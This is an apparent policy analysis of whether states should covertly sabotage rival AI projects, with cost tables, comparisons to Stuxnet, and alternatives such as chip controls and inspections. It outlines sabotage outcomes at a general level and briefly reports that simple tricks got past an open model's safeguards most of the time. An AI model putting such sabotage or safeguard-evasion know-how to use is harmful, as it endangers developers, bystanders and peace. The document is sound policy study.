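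| What the operation does | Likely delay to the project | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a training run without lasting damage | A few days to three weeks | The run resumes from a saved copy |
| Disables a main site when another can take over | Two weeks to three months | Engineers must free up and prepare other machines |
| Disables a main site when no other is large enough | Three to nine months | Repairs, and competition for chips and electrical equipment |
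| Corrupts results for some time before discovery | One to four months | Lost training, and checks on everything else |

Together, these suggest that a successful operation would cause a delay of two weeks to four months, most likely about six weeks. The delay has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of exceeding six months, the threshold Delaney uses. Many attempts would fail and cause no delay. The estimate is somewhat shorter than the three-to-six-month delay that Stuxnet probably caused, mainly because an AI developer can copy its progress and move its work.

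A country would usually lose less time than the company under attack. If the leading developer lost four months and a domestic competitor was two months behind, the country would be set back by at most two months. A state-run project that had absorbed all the country's best chips and researchers would have no close domestic competitor, so it would be a much better target.

Six weeks may nevertheless matter more in AI than five months did at Natanz. Iran had been working on centrifuges for more than 20 years, whereas in early 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in AI. A six-week delay to the whole American effort would therefore have removed about a quarter of its lead. During an intelligence recursion, when AI might advance very quickly, even a short delay could let a rival catch up or give governments time to negotiate. Holding off superintelligence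 for the "some years" that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for would take repeated sabotage against a developer that had already learned to expect it.

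## Whether sabotage would be the cheapest restraint on AI, and who would pay

The cost measure used for Natanz is the sum of direct spending, expected retaliation and lost access, divided by the net delay. For sabotage of an AI project, retaliation matters most. Iran responded to the sabotage mainly with cyberattacks and a few bomb plots. China, the most likely target of an American operation, has nuclear weapons and much better hackers than Iran.

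### What a month of delay would cost

Preparation may add little to what governments already spend. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. But AI companies keep changing their systems, so spies would have to keep renewing their access. The middle estimate below is $300 million, the same as for Stuxnet, on the guess that these two effects roughly cancel out.

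Even a small risk of war can outweigh all the other costs. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney doubts that even superintelligence could disable every enemy warhead, so this danger would probably last until late in the race. If a war would do the attacker $10 trillion of harm, a one-in-10,000 chance of war adds $1 billion to the expected cost, and a one-in-100 chance adds $100 billion. Nobody knows the true chance, though *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds a low probability of war over AI in absolute terms.

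The attacker's own data centers are also exposed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The United States therefore has more targets but can absorb more damage. If each country disabled 2 percent of the world's total in the other, China would lose a fifth of its share and the United States about 3 percent of its own. An attack on the one American site hosting an important training run would do far more harm than the 3 percent figure suggests.

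An attacker would use the same spies and software to damage a project and to monitor how close it is to a dangerous model. If they were discovered, the attacker would lose its access and could lose its warning just when it needed it most.

The table below combines these judgments. The middle case assumes a 20 percent chance of retaliation that does $5 billion of harm and a one-in-10,000 chance of war. It also assumes that half of all attempts fail, which cuts the likely six-week delay to an average of about three weeks.

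| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Expected retaliation short of war | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected cost of war | – | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Access lost | $50 million | $150 million | $500 million |
| Net delay | 4 months | 0.75 months | 0.25 months |
| Cost per month | $50 million | $3.3 billion | $426 billion |

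Even without retaliation, the middle case would cost $600 million per month of delay, nearly seven times the figure for Stuxnet, because the delay is so short. None of the cases includes the possibility that the attack would speed up the rival's work. If the attack led the rival government to pool its chips and researchers in one protected project, and this saved a month, the middle case would yield no delay.

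### What the time is worth

AI improves so fast that a short delay is visible on a chart. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-month delay equals about 2.3 points of progress.

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Epoch gave it a score of 157.3, about five points below the best American model. An American model had passed that score in March, so China was a little over four months behind. A two-month delay to all the leading American developers would have closed nearly half the gap, and the same delay to China would have widened it to more than six months. These figures cover only released models, and the scores have margins of error of two or three points.

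Progress may have sped up since then. The record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, about twice the usual pace, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that the latest score is a single data point. If that pace continued, the record would rise nearly five points in two months.

However, a higher score is not dangerous in itself, and if nobody uses the delay, the same model just arrives later. The delay is useful if a rival catches up, software companies fix flaws the new model would have found, or governments agree on limits.

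If an agreement would be worth $1 trillion to the attacker, and a two-month delay raises the chance of reaching one by a percentage point, the delay is worth $10 billion. That is $5 billion a month, more than the middle estimate of its cost. If the chance rises by only half a point, the delay is worth $2.5 billion a month and the operation loses money. The sabotage does harm if the other side discovers it and walks out of the talks, a risk the April 2021 explosion at Natanz created.

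### Does AI make sabotage cheaper?

AI models can now find and exploit software flaws cheaply. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Working backward from the fixes without human help, the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. In an offline test, it broke six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

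Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, Zhipu AI, but a US government testing center separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

AI also helps attackers understand industrial equipment. Sabin reports that the security company Claroty used AI to redo six months of research on one brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Claroty sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicize the result, but suspected Iranian hackers had just attacked this equipment in Europe.

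Defenders benefit too. Fasano and colleagues report that organizations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared. But the head start is short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones. A leading AI company can search its own systems with its newest models before anyone else has them, but a government working with a rival company may have models nearly as good.

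Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how fast defenders can install fixes. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a published fix. If attackers need 60 days to work out an attack from the fix, the company is safe. If AI cuts that to two days, the company is exposed for 28 days. If the company also uses AI to test and install the fix within a day, it is safe again. AI developers can probably do this for most of their software, but not for the controllers that run a data center's power and cooling. Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, took two years to fix one of the weaknesses Stuxnet used.

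AI therefore probably lowers the cost of breaking in faster than the cost of defense, at least for equipment that is slow to repair. The cost of causing a month's delay should fall much less than the cost of breaking in. Programming accounted for at most $2 million of the roughly $300 million that Stuxnet probably cost, so writing the code for free would have saved less than 1 percent. Claroty's result suggests savings on research as well, but it concerned a commercial product, whereas the attackers at Natanz had to learn a secret layout. Even if hacking were cheap, a developer could still restart a training run from a saved copy.

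AI could also make retaliation harder to predict. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's coding style. As more states and criminal groups learn to attack data centers, a government might get the blame for an operation it had nothing to do with.

### Export controls, inspections and open threats

#### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia despite the controls.

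The controls may also cost more per month of delay than they appear to, because chip companies bear most of the cost, which doesn't show up in government budgets. Suppose the controls cost American companies $10 billion a year in lost profit, or $40 billion over four years. To match the middle estimate of what sabotage costs per month of delay, they would have to set China back by about a year. In mid-2026 China was only a little over four months behind, although without the controls it might have been level or ahead.

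But controls have advantages not covered by this comparison. They affect every project in China, so a second company cannot simply take over from the first. They also limit how many copies of a finished model the country can run, and they do not have to stay secret to work.

#### Inspections

Britain is the main government now promoting an international agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relayed a report that Burnham, the prime minister, was offering Britain as an honest broker. On November 30 he set out four aims for a "Manchester Compact," according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

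- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

None of these aims limits how powerful a model may be or how many chips a developer may use. The compact would resemble the inspection part of the 2015 Iran deal without the cap on centrifuges, and would not by itself gain any time. It could make a later cap possible, because governments would have some way to check who was complying. It is still only a proposal. Britain hopes to turn it into an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, and a two-month delay is short compared with a year of diplomacy.

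If a cap followed, inspection would be cheap. Suppose it cost $1 billion a year and the cap slowed the most dangerous work by six months in that year. Each month of delay would then cost about $170 million, a twentieth of the middle estimate for sabotage. However, a government that accepts a cap slows its own companies as well. That is a drawback if it wants to stay ahead, because sabotage would have spared their progress, but not if it fears losing control of AI and so wants them to slow down too.

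A RAND report on the AI race concludes that countries will still have reasons to speed up until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could help create ways to coordinate, because wary rivals would not accept a halt unless someone could detect and stop cheating. They suggest checking where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centers. Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of attack. Both sides could support inspection, but they disagree about what would persuade a rival to allow it.

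#### Open threats

A threat costs almost nothing if it works, and it does not have to be precise. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have said they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect deterrence to work in an AI race. In its nuclear example, a state attacks first only if the prize is worth more than [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where I is the up-front cost, D the damage from a nuclear war, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 120 when π is 50 percent and 1,000 when π is 10 percent. A state with a secure arsenal can therefore wait safely.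 The model includes no such protection in an AI race, because whoever comes second is left with almost nothing.

If that is right, threatening to punish a state after it has built superintelligence would not hold it back. Threatening to wreck the project beforehand might, because sabotage lowers the state's chance of winning. But the developer has to believe the threat, and the most convincing way for an attacker to prove it can reach the project is to show how, which lets the developer shut it out. A government therefore cannot easily use the same access for both open threats and secret sabotage.

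### Which restraint suits which project

These comparisons assume a rival state. For other targets, sabotage has less to offer.

A government worried about a company in an allied country can talk to that country's government, refuse to supply chips, or attach conditions to contracts. Goldman says six Gulf states pledged more than $2 trillion of AI-related investment with the United States on condition that they also give up Chinese alternatives. This suggests how much influence the United States can have over a partner that wants its technology. Secretly attacking an ally's company would put the alliance at risk for something Washington could probably get by asking. The exception would be an ally that refused to restrain a company close to an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have good reason to worry about such a project, since losing control of it would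 endanger them too. The same applies to US allies worried about an American company.

Small projects are poor targets for a different reason. An operation costing hundreds of millions of dollars makes no sense against a group that spent a few million, and there may be dozens of such groups. Once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no attack can destroy them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the spread of AI to terrorists and other rogue actors as a separate problem from the contest between great powers and rely on nonproliferation to deal with it.

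*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether advanced AI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to do great harm. If the second risk is greater, sabotaging one large project would not address most of the danger.

| Target | Probably the cheapest restraint | When sabotage might make sense |
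|---|---|---|
| Rival state's leading project | Agreed limits with inspection; chip controls until then | A short emergency with no time for anything else |
| Company in an allied country | Diplomacy, and conditions on chips and contracts | Almost never |
| Small project | Chip controls, safeguards before release, and faster repair of software flaws | Before release, if police or regulators cannot reach it |

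### Could the US–Israeli partnership recur?

Taiwan would be the nearest equivalent of Israel in an American operation against a Chinese AI project. It has more to fear from Chinese military dominance than any other state. Its people speak the language, many have worked in Chinese industry, and its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan could therefore offer knowledge of people and supply chains, as Israel did. The United States would bring money, AI models, and data centers on which to test an attack. A larger partner could again want the Netherlands' access to a supplier, this time ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines. This is a guess about who would be useful, and there is no evidence that any of them is planning such an operation.

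Taiwan would find it much harder than Israel did to get the United States to pay for sabotage by threatening to act alone. Israel could attack Iran and survive the response, but a Taiwanese attack on Chinese data centers could bring on the invasion Taiwan most wants to avoid. Washington would therefore have reason to doubt the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

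A nuclear-armed target changes the American calculation. In the earlier burden-sharing example, a campaign cost 12 and brought the hegemon a delay worth 10, and avoiding the ally's war was worth another 5. Now suppose a war with China would do the hegemon 100 units of harm. Joint sabotage reduces by *p* the chance that the ally starts this war, but has its own chance *q* of starting one. The campaign is then worth 10 + 100(*p* − *q*) to the hegemon, which exceeds its cost when *p* is more than two percentage points above *q*.

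A dominant power might pay for the whole sabotage campaign to avert even a slightly believable threat that its ally will act alone, but only if joint sabotage is clearly less likely to start a war than the ally acting alone. If the two risks are about equal, the dominant power does better to restrain its ally in other ways, such as promising firmer protection or refusing to supply weapons. Washington had such options with Israel in 2008, and Taiwan depends even more on American support.

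A partnership against an American project might look more like the one against Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Because Russia has nuclear weapons and experienced hackers, China would have to take seriously a Russian threat to act alone. That could give China a reason to pay for a quieter joint operation, with Russia contributing its spies.

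The country leading in AI may not need an ally to push it toward sabotage. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another state from getting one. If so, the leading country would have the most to gain from sabotage and would probably pay for it, with its allies contributing only what they could supply more cheaply.

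### Who would suffer the retaliation

The 2026 war shows how a conflict between other countries can harm those that host data centers. Goldman reports that Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Iran justified its second attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain by saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

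Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington, arguing that the US made hosting the data centers a test of loyalty and then also used them for its military. The Gulf governments chose to host them and expected to profit, but neither those governments nor the businesses whose records were stored there chose the war.

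Sabotage of a Chinese AI project could harm similar bystanders. China might prefer to hit an American company's data center in a third country, because an attack on American soil would be more likely to start a war. Private companies are already paying some of the cost. Goldman reports that insurance for data centers has become much more expensive and that some insurers won't cover certain risks. A government planning sabotage would not see these costs in its own budget, so it would probably underestimate the total.

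### The case for covert action and the case against it

Covert action makes most sense in an emergency. Suppose a rival is a few weeks from starting an intelligence recursion, talks on a limit are close to success, and a spy is already inside the project. Chip controls would take years to have much effect, inspectors would need the rival's consent, and a missile strike could start a war. Only sabotage might delay the rival by six weeks soon enough to help. It would not slow the attacker's own work, and if nobody admitted to it, both governments could keep negotiating. Its cost per month of delay would matter little because no other option could provide that delay in time.

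A government in that position would also be most likely to make a mistake. Its intelligence about the project might be wrong, as Hendrycks and Khoja's critics fear. The rival would be watching for an attack and might see one as the start of an attempt to dominate it. If the rival discovered the sabotage, it would have a strong reason to hide its work and keep inspectors out, much as Iran removed cameras after the attack at Karaj. *Against racing to AGI* also questions how vulnerable a large, state-supported project would be to cyberattack. Six weeks later, the attacker would face the same project with better defenses, and would probably have lost its spy.

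The case against sabotage as an everyday restraint is stronger. It costs more per month than a working agreement would, it carries a risk of war that nobody can measure, and each success makes the next one harder. Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes. That is a reason not to use up its best access on a short delay.

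The case for sabotage in an emergency is harder to dismiss, but it requires a government to have access before the emergency begins. If keeping that access costs $100 million a year for ten years, and the attack then has an even chance of gaining six weeks, each expected month gained costs about $1.3 billion, not counting the cost of any retaliation. That could still be worth paying if the government knew how it would use the time.
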